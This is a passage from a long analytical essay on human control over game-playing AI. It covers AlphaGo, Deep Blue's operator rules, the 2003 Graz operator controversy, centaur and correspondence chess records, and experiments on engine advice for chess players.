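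Lee won the fourth game, the only one in which the threshold mattered. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances was about 70 percent at move 79 but fell sharply at move 87, according to the American radio station WFAE (2016). The earlier estimate was too high because the program had misjudged the significance of a move by Lee. AlphaGo played on, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that Lee won by resignation after 180 moves, so Huang must have placed more than forty stones after the estimate fell.

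If someone at DeepMind had been ready to correct AlphaGo's play, they would have relied on the program's estimate of its chance of winning, which was wrong in the fourth game just when they needed it. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let a group of its own stones die, which looked like another blunder to a strong human player. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, later went through the program's data and reports in *Challenge Match* that its estimate had barely changed. It was above 70 percent by move 68 and reached 92 percent by move 144. Fan still considered the exchange foolish as Go, but it hadn't put AlphaGo behind. A supervisor would have missed the mistake in the fourth game by trusting the estimate, but might have interfered needlessly in the fifth by trusting human judgment instead.

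DeepMind did use its authority over the terms of the match. The players would normally have drawn for colours before the fifth game, but Lee, who had just won with White, asked to play Black, and the team agreed. AlphaGo had no part in this decision, though it got White, which Fan said it preferred. DeepMind could also have stopped play. People decided who would play which colour and when the program should resign, and left the play in between to AlphaGo. The Seoul match provides no evidence of what an operator does when he disagrees with the machine, because nothing suggests that Huang ever had to choose between AlphaGo's move and his own judgment.

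### Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

IBM's operators had more formal power. *Rules*, a condensed version of the contract for the 1996 match in Philadelphia, published by IBM, required the operator to play Deep Blue's chosen move on the board and press the clock. But the operator could also offer a draw, accept one or resign, "with or without consulting DEEP BLUE", even though the operator could tell the machine how much time was left only if it had requested this.

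The rules for the 1997 rematch in New York, which Yergin (2005) reposted on a computer chess forum in *A Blast from the past*, were similar. The operator kept the same power over draws and resignation, and now had to relay draw offers and refusals to Deep Blue promptly. Both sets of rules also allowed IBM to replace any or all of the hardware and software during a game, as long as it wasn't Kasparov's turn to move. In 1997 IBM had to do this from a terminal in its control room, away from the board, wherever possible. Yergin calls that rule "quite revealing", understandably, because someone who may change the program between moves can influence the next move without touching a piece.

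An operator who accidentally played a different move from the machine's couldn't do much harm, because both sets of rules required the arbiter to restore the position and adjust the clocks once anyone discovered the mistake. But Kasparov couldn't see which move the machine had chosen, so if IBM's staff had agreed to play a grandmaster's move in place of Deep Blue's, he would have had no direct way of telling.

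IBM's team is known to have used its power over draws at least once. In the fifth game in 1996, Kasparov offered a draw after his 23rd move. The Deep Blue team declined, and the machine lost. Kasparov won the match 4–2. Had the team accepted, he would have scored half a point less but still won the match, assuming the same result in the last game. It isn't clear whether the team consulted Deep Blue before declining, but the rules made the decision theirs. A person could make it sensibly without following the machine's search, since it depended partly on the match score and on how much risk the team wanted to take.

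The rematch is better known for suspected human intervention, which nobody has shown took place. IBM's *Deep Blue* records the machine's 3½–2½ victory, the first by a computer over a reigning world champion at standard tournament time controls. Kasparov was shocked by its play in the second game, and according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he resigned in a position that may have been a draw. A draw would have tied the match if the remaining games had gone the same way. He came to suspect that people had helped the machine, and after the match he joked that IBM might have more players on the bench who were too shy to show themselves.

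This suspicion covers both strong players advising a team on how to improve its program and a person choosing moves during a game. Nothing in the published rules forbade such advice, but choosing moves would have broken the rule that the operator plays the move Deep Blue has chosen. No evidence has emerged that anyone chose moves for the machine, and a surprisingly good move is weak evidence because IBM built the machine to find such moves.

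The rules did little to settle the matter. In 1996 the operator had to give the arbiter a computer printout within an hour of each game. Yergin's text of the 1997 rules has no such clause, though it may have survived elsewhere in the contract. A printout that listed only the moves wouldn't have helped much. To rule out human help, an arbiter would have needed a record of what the machine calculated and of every change that people made to it. Such a record would have protected IBM as much as Kasparov, and it is the kind that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want, one that links each action to the human decisions behind it.

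The rules of another match, which appear in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer*, restrict the operator more tightly. The operator may not force or delay the machine's moves, and may change its settings during a game only in a few listed situations. The operator still resigns and handles draws for the machine, but only on terms set out in a separate clause.

### Graz, 2003

The World Computer Chess Championship, a tournament for programs, took place in November 2003 in an exhibition hall inside the castle hill in Graz, Austria. According to Newborn (2011), in *2003*, this was the first championship organised by the newly formed International Computer Games Association (ICGA).

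ChessBase's *Fritz and Shredder win Computer Chess Championship* (2003) reports that the first rule in computer chess had always been that the human operator stays completely passive. This was a firm custom, but the written rules were less clear. They did not specify how to claim a draw by repetition, so the rules of human tournament play applied by default. Under those rules, a player may claim a draw when the same position is about to occur for the third time, but must announce the move and make the claim before playing the move on the board. The player may also choose to play on instead of claiming.

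In practice, the operator read the program's move off the screen, made it on the board, pressed the clock and typed in the opponent's reply. He also fetched the tournament director if there was something to claim, since the program could only display a message.

In the last round, Shredder, a program by Stefan Meyer-Kahlen that had already won the title many times, played Jonny, an amateur program written and operated by Johannes Zwanzger. Shredder's display soon showed an advantage of more than ten pawns. Then, apparently because of a bug, Shredder began to give check repeatedly with its rook, while Jonny's king moved back and forth. The same position occurred after Jonny's 33rd, 35th and 37th moves. Jonny's screen showed a score of 0.00 and the German for "threefold repetition of position".

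Zwanzger made the move on the board, entered Shredder's reply and let the game continue. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to draw with Meyer-Kahlen in this way "just because his program has a bug". Shredder stopped repeating moves and gave checkmate on move 51.

The win put Shredder level with Fritz on 9½ points out of 11. A draw would have left Shredder on 9 and made Fritz the champion. ChessBase's *Shredder wins the Computer World Championship* (2003) reports that Shredder then took the title in a play-off, drawing the first game and winning the second. Jonny finished with 4 points in the published results, only half a point less than a draw would have given it.

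The ICGA let the win stand. Its president, David Levy, argued that there had been two valid ways to claim a draw. The program could have announced its move and displayed a message claiming a draw, which the operator would then have had to report to the tournament director, Jaap van den Herik. Or the operator could himself have gone to the director before completing the move. Levy held that Jonny's message was information rather than a claim, and that it was too late to claim a draw once the move was on the board.

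ChessBase found this unconvincing. Programs had always announced repetitions in an alert box, and it knew of none that formally claimed a draw from the arbiter, so the ruling seemed to cast doubt on every earlier draw of this kind. It also asked whether a move would stand if an operator played it by mistake. The Deep Blue rules dealt with such errors by restoring the position. Zwanzger, however, passed on all of Jonny's moves correctly and changed the result only by not claiming a draw.

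The strongest objection came from Amir Ban, who programmed Deep Junior and had watched the events. He accepted that a human player may decline to claim a draw out of chivalry, but argued that an operator must not make decisions against the program's interests. He compared Zwanzger's choice to that of an operator whose opponent, because of a bug, has just left its last pawn open to capture. Taking the pawn would leave the opponent with a king and knight, which cannot win, but the operator resigns instead. Ban thought no director would allow such a resignation.

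The accounts differ on what Zwanzger did before he played the move. In Levy's version, Zwanzger made the move, pressed the clock and then went to call the director, who ruled on a claim for a draw. In Ban's version, Zwanzger first went to the director, Van den Herik, and asked for permission to continue the game. Van den Herik misheard or misunderstood him and told him to wait. Zwanzger had played the move by the time Van den Herik reached the board, and Van den Herik rejected a draw claim that Zwanzger had never wanted to make. Ban says the officials learned of this only after announcing their ruling, when Zwanzger told a meeting of programmers. Van den Herik replied that the operator might be censured, but that his intentions didn't change the sequence of events.

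If Ban is right, Zwanzger noticed that he might lack the authority to play on, tried to get it from the one person who could grant it, and went ahead after a confused exchange. That would mean he did not go rogue. Ban's account is detailed and explains how Zwanzger could appear to be asking for a draw when he wanted to lose. But Ban had a small interest in the matter, since on the published results Deep Junior finished with 9 points and would have shared second place with Shredder if the game had been a draw. ChessBase had a larger interest because it sells Fritz.

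Zwanzger comes close to meeting the conditions for meaningful human control over this one decision. He knew he could have a draw, he had a reason not to want one, and the result followed from that reason. It is less certain that he knew how his decision would affect the title. Ban says he did, but Fritz had seemed headed for a draw in its own last game, and many spectators were already celebrating Shredder as champion. Zwanzger plainly lacked recognised authority to decide during the game. As Jonny's author, he could have exercised that authority a week earlier by programming Jonny never to claim a draw by repetition, and nobody would have called that interference.

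Levy's ruling also left operators with more discretion than the custom did. It required them to fetch the director if the program displayed a proper claim, but otherwise only allowed them to do so. ChessBase concluded, with some sarcasm, that operators could now decide how to act on minor bugs.

### Wuzhen, 2017

In Pair Go, two teams of two play each other, and partners take turns placing their side's stones. In May 2017, the professional Gu Li and one copy of AlphaGo played Black against the professional Lian Xiao and another copy at an event in Wuzhen, China, where AlphaGo also played its last public match. Unlike Huang or Zwanzger, the two professionals were players themselves, and each chose half of his side's moves.

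Partners could not discuss strategy. The standard *Rules of Pair Go* let partners exchange information only through their moves, except that they may confirm whose turn it is, and the player to move may ask for the partner's consent to resign, which the partner may refuse. It isn't certain that the organisers at Wuzhen used this text, but what happened there fits it. Under these rules, the partner's veto is limited because the player to move can resign for both without asking, and the partner can't retract the resignation.

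Gu could not block or take back AlphaGo's moves. A person again placed the stones for the program. He could play his own stones as he liked, even in ways that spoiled AlphaGo's plans.

The coordination went badly, at least for a while. CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that problems surfaced after twenty minutes. AlphaGo had begun making moves that broke with Go tradition, on both sides of the board, and after about thirty stones both professionals hesitated for a long time. Lian used up his hour and had to play every later move within a minute. He then found a weakness in Black's position on the left, and a fierce fight followed.

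After move 198, Black's AlphaGo proposed to resign, but Gu refused. The pair played on until move 220 and then resigned. If the partners kept alternating, Gu placed five more stones after his refusal and AlphaGo placed six.

The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) gives a much more cheerful account of the partnership. It says that AlphaGo and its teammates agreed with each other's moves, though they sometimes surprised each other. That text was adapted from DeepMind's own report, and the slow play CGTN described is hard to reconcile with easy agreement. Both accounts may be partly right, since a professional can spend ten minutes trying to understand a move and then come to approve of it. But a commentator quoted by Google (2017) went too far when he compared the professionals to doctors who accept "prescriptions" from AlphaGo, because a doctor can decline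 a recommendation, while Gu and Lian had to continue from moves their partner had already played.

Gu's refusal overrode his partner AlphaGo, which waited for his answer and then kept playing. This reverses the usual worry about off switches, because the machine proposed to stop and the person made it carry on. The override didn't change who won, presumably because the position was already lost. Gu may have hoped that Lian, who was short of time, would make a mistake, or he may simply have wanted to see more of the game. Either would have been a sensible reason to play on in an exhibition, even if AlphaGo's estimate was right.

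### Authority and effect

Zwanzger had the least recognised authority but the largest effect. Custom required him to be passive, yet his decision changed who became world champion. Gu had a recognised say in whether to resign, but his refusal only made a lost game 22 moves longer. The difference came from their positions on the board. Zwanzger had a draw available in a game that turned out to decide the title, while Gu's game was already lost. If Gu had refused to resign and then won, people would probably describe the game as a triumph of human judgment, though his control over AlphaGo would have been no greater.

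The rules also did not predict very well what people could do. IBM's operators had explicit authority over draws and resignation, but the company's power to change the program during play probably mattered more. Operators in Graz were by custom supposed to be passive, but the tournament depended on them for nearly everything. An operator remains passive because he wants to, or because someone who could detect interference is watching. Huang wanted the result his machine was playing for, whereas Zwanzger, for a few minutes, wanted a different result from the one his machine was playing for.

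Apart from the stones that Gu and Lian placed themselves, the documented human decisions were about accepting or claiming a draw, resigning, or choosing colours, rather than which move to play. This is probably because such decisions take much less skill than picking a better move than AlphaGo's. A person far weaker than the machine can recognise a repeated position, know that his opponent is short of time, or decide what would be a fair or worthwhile way for the game to end, all without reading a search tree. These cases suggest that people keep some real control over when and how a game ends long after they can no longer correct the play, provided that someone has given them the authority or, as in Graz, failed to stop them.

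Four events are too few to show how common this behavior is. The results from Graz alone list 88 pairings, a few of them forfeits, and only the game between Shredder and Jonny became famous for what its operator did. Most operators presumably relay the moves and leave nothing to write about. Others may have made small decisions that nobody noticed, such as not mentioning a message on the screen. The reports leave out both kinds, so they don't show whether operators interfere often or rarely.

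The low stakes also matter. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said the day in Wuzhen "wasn't really about winning or losing", according to Google. Zwanzger gave away half a point that his program hardly needed, to a colleague whose work he respected. People might be less generous if they had more to lose, or more reluctant to go against a machine's recommendation if others would blame them for a bad outcome. No one can know whether Gu would have refused if his side had been ahead, or whether Zwanzger would have claimed the draw against a stranger.

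## Tournament records of humans playing with engines

The people beside AlphaGo and Deep Blue made few recorded decisions. In some chess tournaments, however, everyone may use an engine and a person can choose every move. A person and an engine that play together, with the person making the final choice, are called a centaur team. Centaur teams have played thousands of recorded games, which are much better evidence of how much people help an engine than of whether they control it.

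### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played six games of what he called advanced chess against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. Both could call up several engines with a click and look up positions in databases of millions of games. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played.

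The Independent's *Chess* column reports that the two finished level, with two wins each and two draws. Kasparov then won a blitz play-off without computers, in the column's view the only decent chess of the event. The Independent also reports that a year later Viswanathan Anand, using the engine Hiarcs, beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. León kept the format for five years, though ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* admits that it had few fans and many critics. The matches couldn't show what a person adds to an engine, because no engine played alone.

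Freestyle tournaments, held online on the Playchess server, removed that restriction. Anyone could enter with any combination of people, engines and books, or leave an engine to play by itself. The first large one, in 2005, had $20,000 in prizes and gave each side an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two machines running Hydra on special chess hardware, with 16 and 32 processors, were unexpectedly eliminated in the main section. The only unassisted machine to get further then lost badly to a grandmaster with a less powerful computer, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. With four teams left, ChessBase tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

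Four days later two amateurs won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½–1½, who also had engines and a colleague rated above 2600. Some of their opponents were rated 1000 points higher than they were, a gap at which the weaker player is normally expected to score about 0.3 percent. Many people guessed that Kasparov was secretly helping them. Kasparov, who eight years earlier had suspected IBM of hiding a human player behind its machine, denied it.

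The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what their engines agreed on. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the best ones in two engines, Shredder and Fritz, whose typical misjudgments they had studied. For the third game of the final, the only decisive one, they chose an opening variation that Stephen had tried in hundreds of online games, and by move 16 they had more time on the clock than at the start. At move 23 they rejected the pawn move that nearly every engine preferred and moved their queen instead, so that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns.

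In a passage that Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces, Kasparov draws the general lesson from this tournament that weak players with machines and a better process had outdone a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, strong players with machines and a worse process. The winners' account makes this plausible, but a single game decided the final, and nobody measured the quality of anyone's process separately from the results, so "better process" can come to mean whatever the winners did. "Weak" is also a little unfair to someone who knew his opening as well as Stephen did. ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle qualifier* gives Kasparov's conclusion some further support, since it lists Cramton among the finalists again, under another name.

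### Did people keep helping?

The 2005 tournament became the standard evidence that a person with an engine beats an engine alone, and people have since applied the centaur idea well beyond chess, including to military decisions. *How To Become A Centaur* (Case, 2018) attributes the result to people being good at long-term strategy and engines at calculation. Case hopes that people will keep an edge somewhere because of a "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random chance on all possible problems. But chess is only one problem, so the theorem doesn't rule out a program becoming better than people at every part of it.

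Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a less encouraging history of advanced chess, in which the human role shrank over time. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players relied mostly on the engines and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, in Gwern's account, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and humans contributed mainly by preparing openings.

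The early results favour the centaurs. Nickel (2006) reports in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* that a team driven by Hydra won the second event. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master playing with his own engine, Rybka, came second, and Rybka without Rajlich came third. In these reports, this is the closest thing to a test of one engine with and without a person, but it is a weak test because Rajlich was not a typical user, the two entries may have run on different computers, and they finished only one place apart. Four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The organisers then lengthened the games so that people could play "a more constructive role". Rajlich's team won the third event, and Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek won the fourth.

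By June 2007 the advantage of having a person choose the moves was hard to see. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) covers the main stage of the sixth freestyle event, which had 112 entries. About half of them let their engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten that qualified for the final, so entries had about the same chance of qualifying with or without a person choosing the moves. In Nickel's table, the five qualifying centaurs scored a total of 29 points out of 40, and so did the five engines. Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, came first in this stage, and no grandmaster qualified, but no engine playing alone had yet won a freestyle title.

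Gwern's date looks about right, but the same table gives little support to his explanation. The five centaurs who qualified didn't lose a game, while the five engines lost three. These are only the players who did well enough to qualify, though, and one of the centaurs had time to choose moves in only two of his eight games. Machines failed too. Sujay Jagannathan, who entered the winning machine, had come second last in the previous final, which he blamed on endgame bugs, lost connections and a bad move from the engine's opening book. People may have lost their advantage mainly because engines left them less to correct, rather than because people made more mistakes than before.

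Automatic play caused so many technical problems that the organisers considered making everyone enter their moves by hand. An owner who only copied the engine's moves would then have been a relay, like Huang, and observers could not have told the entry apart from a centaur.

### The same players with and without engines

Freestyle results combine the effects of the person's skill, the engine and the hardware. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tried to separate these effects by following the same people through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. In 2017 they gathered data on all official centaur and engine tournaments held until then. They identified 112 entrants as members of FIDE, the international chess federation, and added those players' conventional games since 2000. Players in centaur games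 could consult an engine at any time, while in engine games the engine played alone after a person had selected it, tuned its settings and prepared its databases.

The average player in the sample was rated just over 1800 and the average engine 3155. The two rating scales are only roughly comparable, but if they matched, the player would be expected to score about 0.04 percent against the engine.

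For each format, Krakowski and colleagues estimated how the chances of a win, a draw and a loss changed with the player's human chess rating, after allowing for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the player's age and other factors. The table compares players whose ratings differ by 183 points (one standard deviation).

| Format | Games analysed | Share drawn | Average length in single turns | Effect of a rating 183 points higher |
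|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 39% | 80 | Chance of winning up about 22 percentage points, chance of losing down about 16 |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% | 100 | No detectable effect on winning, chance of losing down about 2 points |
| Engine | 122 | 77% | 140 | No detectable effect |

Chess strength mattered a great deal in conventional games but had almost no effect in centaur games, where players used engines. The one remaining effect was on losses. It was about an eighth as large as in conventional games, and Krakowski and colleagues call it negligible. The engine's rating didn't predict results either, probably because strong engines are cheap or free and nearly everybody used one. Players in centaur games made bad moves at about 16 percent of the conventional rate, and they also made fewer exceptionally good ones.

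Skill at working with engines, measured by a player's earlier results in centaur and engine tournaments, did make a difference. A player one standard deviation better on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. Past results may predict later ones for many reasons, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines a player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

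This skill had no detectable link with ordinary chess strength in centaur games, and if anything a slightly negative one in engine games. The researchers could find the backgrounds of twelve of the twenty tournament winners, and ten of those had studied computing or data science and worked in the field. Only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1994. These findings support Kasparov's claim better than one surprising final does. They don't show what the better process consists of, and an extensive search found nobody who explained exactly how people add value in engine chess.

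The study also doesn't show whether a centaur beats its own engine playing alone. Centaurs played other centaurs and engines played other engines, so the figures compare better users with worse ones. They would look much the same if every user weakened the engine and the most skilled users weakened it least. The extra draws in engine games don't settle the question either, because people may have made mistakes that engines wouldn't, or taken risks in order to win. The engine tournaments also took place only from 2014 to 2016, when the programs were stronger than in the early centaur events. Researchers have since simulated centaur teams, which allows a direct comparison between a centaur and its engine.

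The results for engine games are fragile because they rest on only 122 games. When Krakowski and colleagues added the engines' ratings to the analysis, they had complete data for just 74 games, and the effect of the player's skill was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, since the effect was also not significant when they analysed the same 74 games without the ratings. The main analysis pools centaur games from 2005 onwards, so it can't show whether people's contribution faded around 2007, as Gwern thinks. It also stops in 2017, just before neural-network engines became widely available.

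### Correspondence chess

More recent records come from correspondence chess, the form of the game that gives people the most time to review an engine's choices. Players once sent their moves by post and now use a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, and in a recent world championship final they had 50 days for every ten moves.

Wins are now rare. In the final that ran from 2020 to 2022, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, and one player had 13 of the 17 losses. Without his games, the draw rate was 97 percent. The American Jon Edwards took the title with two wins and 14 draws, and he admits that one of those wins came from a clerical error.

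No one won a game through play in the next final. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten of which followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten people now share the title. The final after that started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified people willing to take part. By August 2026, 54 percent of its games had finished, all as draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

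These results fit Gwern's account better than the freestyle tables do. Clerical errors and deaths produce much of the small difference that remains between the players, so a person helps the score most by copying the moves correctly and living to finish the game. But both players in a correspondence game have engines and plenty of time, so their contributions might be large and still cancel out. That seems unlikely to happen in almost every game, since people differ in skill and one player should occasionally win.

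Edwards doesn't accept that his computers won the title for him. *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes his new opening moves and long-term manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". In his view, engines still plan poorly over many moves when the pawns are locked in place. His examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) partly support this view. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that at first seemed to lose a piece. White's winning position became clear only after several more moves, so a shallow search would have dismissed the move.

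That game dates from before the neural-network engines, which Edwards says have changed everything. In his example from the world championship final, a game against Sergey Osipov, he wanted to lure one of Black's pawns forward to a square where it would harm Black's position. He manoeuvred for 37 moves to get it part of the way. He believed he could force it further, but he would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn. Edwards had followed his own plan for weeks or months and got the same half point as nearly everyone else.

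Programs have also begun to take over what centaur players used to do. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, from February 2024, says the person's main job was to decide which engine to follow when their recommendations differed, and that this stopped making sense years ago. Engines have since become more varied, so the choice matters again, but now a program makes it. The post quotes a Wired report on a DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. The system played better than AlphaZero alone and solved more of the puzzles designed to be hard for engines, because it could switch to another version when one got stuck. Cramton and Stephen did something similar by hand with Shredder and Fritz. Nobody seems to have tested whether a person choosing among the same ten versions would do worse, but few people could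 judge between them nearly as fast.

### The score and the player's aims

Case claims that centaurs win, and that pairing people with AI also solves the moral problem of making sure that AI shares human goals and values. The tournaments can't support the second claim because they hardly ever test it. The players wanted to win, and programmers had built the engines to win. Because players and engines shared this aim, a run of draws doesn't show whether a player questioned every move or copied the engine's first choice.

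The figures on skill have the same limitation, because a player can be good at working with engines either by giving them sensible instructions or by knowing when to leave them alone. In engine tournaments, the people whose skill mattered chose none of the moves. They picked and tuned the program beforehand, much as AlphaGo's developers did, and any control they exercised was through that preparation.

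To tell who was directing the play, a researcher would need a record of what the player's own engine recommended, what the player did and why. Krakowski and colleagues graded moves with a later version of Stockfish that the players didn't have. This is a reasonable way to judge the quality of moves, but it doesn't show when players overruled their own engines. Cramton and Stephen's notes do show this, at least for the queen move against Dobrov. They knew what the engines recommended and exercised control by choosing a different move for a stated reason.

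A new scoring system may provide a better test than any of the results so far. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws, and announces a trial of the system with 13 strong players and 78 games, starting in November 2025. The system, by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar, serves as a tie-breaker. A win counts 5–0 and an even draw 2–2, but a draw in which one side has extra material counts 3–1. Engines built for ordinary chess treat all draws as equal, so until someone adapts one, players will have to steer towards the better kind themselves. Rutar expects White to give up lifeless openings. If that happens, the games will show people directing their engines towards an aim that the programs don't have, even if every game is drawn.

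## Experiments with chess players and simulated teams

Tournament records rarely show what a player's engine recommended or how the engine would have scored by itself. Experimenters can record the advice and test the engine separately. They can also randomly assign who gets help, so that a difference in results comes from the help rather than from the kind of person who asks for it.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two claims that people easily run together when they say that a person and an engine work well as a team. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than without it. Synergy means that the team does better than either of them alone:

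augmentation: team's score > person's score alone

synergy: team's score > the higher of the person's score alone and the machine's score alone

Suppose a club player scores 10 percent against a strong opponent, an engine scores 95 percent, and the two together score 80 percent. The team scores 70 points higher than the player alone, which is augmentation, but 15 points lower than the engine alone. A player who only relayed the engine's moves would score 95 percent, the most augmentation the engine can provide, without deciding anything. Synergy, where the team outscores both the player and the engine alone, is better evidence that the person contributes something, because a team that always plays the engine's move can only match the engine.

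### A move or a warning

Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani recruited about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals and including 36 with master titles. They describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, and RealKM lists their 2025 working paper as *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*. The participants played full games. In some, a program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them that the moment was critical without showing the move. They also played games without help.

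Players who saw the best move did better on that turn but worse on the turns that followed, making more mistakes, taking longer to decide and struggling to get back into a rhythm. A warning improved the immediate decision by less but led to stronger play afterwards. INSEAD Knowledge gives no figure for the later decline, but the decline can't have cancelled the whole benefit, because both kinds of help were better than none.

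Strong players benefited more from the warnings than novices did. For experts, warnings provided over 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move. This makes sense because players are much more likely to find a move when they know there is one to find. Many can solve a puzzle in a book that they would overlook in a game, where nobody tells them it is there.

An expert who accepts warnings but not moves therefore gives up less than a third of the benefit and still chooses every move. A novice gives up more to keep the same independence. Even a program that only gives warnings has some influence, because it determines when the player is prompted to think hard. If players learn to relax between warnings, they will be poorly prepared when the program misses a critical moment.

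At least two things could explain why the moves after a revealed move got worse. The players may have stopped thinking, and so had no plan when the help ended. One participant admitted getting lazy and trusting the revealed moves "without calculating". Or the engine's move may have led to a position that the engine would have handled well but the player didn't understand. Lazy players should work out a move before seeing the engine's, while players who wouldn't understand the resulting position may need to see a different move.

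### Advice that the player can follow up

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested advice of that different kind. When an engine rates a move, it assumes that both sides will play well for the rest of the game. A club player who takes the advice has to play the rest of the game as a club player. Narayanan and colleagues therefore rate a move by how the person is likely to do after it:

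gain from a move = player's expected score after the move − player's expected score without help

Suppose a player would score 0.50 on average without help. An engine would score 0.95 after a sacrifice, but this player would probably mishandle the attack and score only 0.45. After a queen exchange, the engine would score 0.80 and the player 0.70, because the resulting position is simple. The engine recommends the sacrifice, which lowers this player's average score by 0.05, while the exchange would have raised it by 0.20.

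To estimate such numbers, the researchers further trained a network from the open-source engine Leela on 256 million positions from online games. They also gave it the players' ratings, so it could predict which move a person of a given strength would play and how the game would probably end. They call the move with the best predicted result for that person the Valuemax move.

In simulated games where the program could help only once, Valuemax's advice was slightly better than Stockfish's at every rating, by over 2 percent for players rated 800 and about 0.3 percent for players rated 2400. When the program could help repeatedly, Valuemax stayed ahead until it was choosing about half of the moves for 800-rated players, but only about one in twenty for 2400-rated players. Beyond those limits Stockfish's advice was better, because it is based on the assumption that a strong player will make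 the following moves, which becomes more accurate as the engine makes more of them.

The researchers then recruited 20 people through local chess clubs, who played 600 games. Detecting differences as small as those in the simulation could have required tens of thousands of games. The researchers therefore picked positions in which their model predicted that Valuemax would do at least 20 percent better than both Stockfish's move and the player's likely move. Each game began with one of the three moves already made, and the participant played on at blitz speed against a program that imitated people of similar strength.

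For players rated under 2000, Valuemax clearly beat both alternatives. At the lowest level it beat Stockfish's move by more than 35 percent. At the highest level Valuemax and Stockfish's move did equally well, although the model had predicted the same 20 percent gap there. The model apparently underestimated how well strong players cope with an engine's ideas.

Every participant took over a position they hadn't created, so the differences in their results came from the positions rather than from laziness. This supports the idea that good moves can lead people into positions where they then make mistakes, but only for positions chosen to show the effect. The effect seems to be small in ordinary positions, so a loss of concentration may still account for most of the later mistakes in the experiment with 300 players.

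The participants could not refuse the advice, so this experiment does not show when people override it. The formal model uses "override" in the opposite sense, to mean that the assistant replaces the person's move. Narayanan and colleagues point out that an assistant allowed to do this only once per game must also decide whether to step in now or wait for a moment when the person needs it more.

Yudkowsky worried about programs that choose their reports by predicting what the reader will do with them, and Valuemax is a mild case. Its prediction serves the player's wish to score well. But a player who wanted to learn how strong players handle the position would get the wrong move and have no way to notice. The program could show both moves with both estimates, such as 0.95 for an engine and 0.45 for the player, so that the player could decide which aim mattered more.

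### A button that reveals the answer

Poulidis and the two Bastanis also ran a longer experiment on whether players should decide for themselves when to get help. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, they recruited over 200 chess students for a 12-week training programme and randomly divided them into two groups. The software, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, had both groups play against an engine adjusted to their level, warned them when a position contained an important opportunity, and showed them afterwards whether they had found the best move. It also gave one group a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

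Students with the button did better in training games, but when the researchers tested everyone without help after 12 weeks, those students had improved by 30 percent and the others by 64 percent. Students with the button used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were hard but that the student could solve. Asking for help with trivial or hopeless problems made little difference.

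Some of the gap may have arisen because the button put students off chess and they practised less. Students with the button completed 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training feel less rewarding. More motivated students lost less, but stronger players lost as much as beginners. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* gives the same two headline figures and names the paper as *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*.

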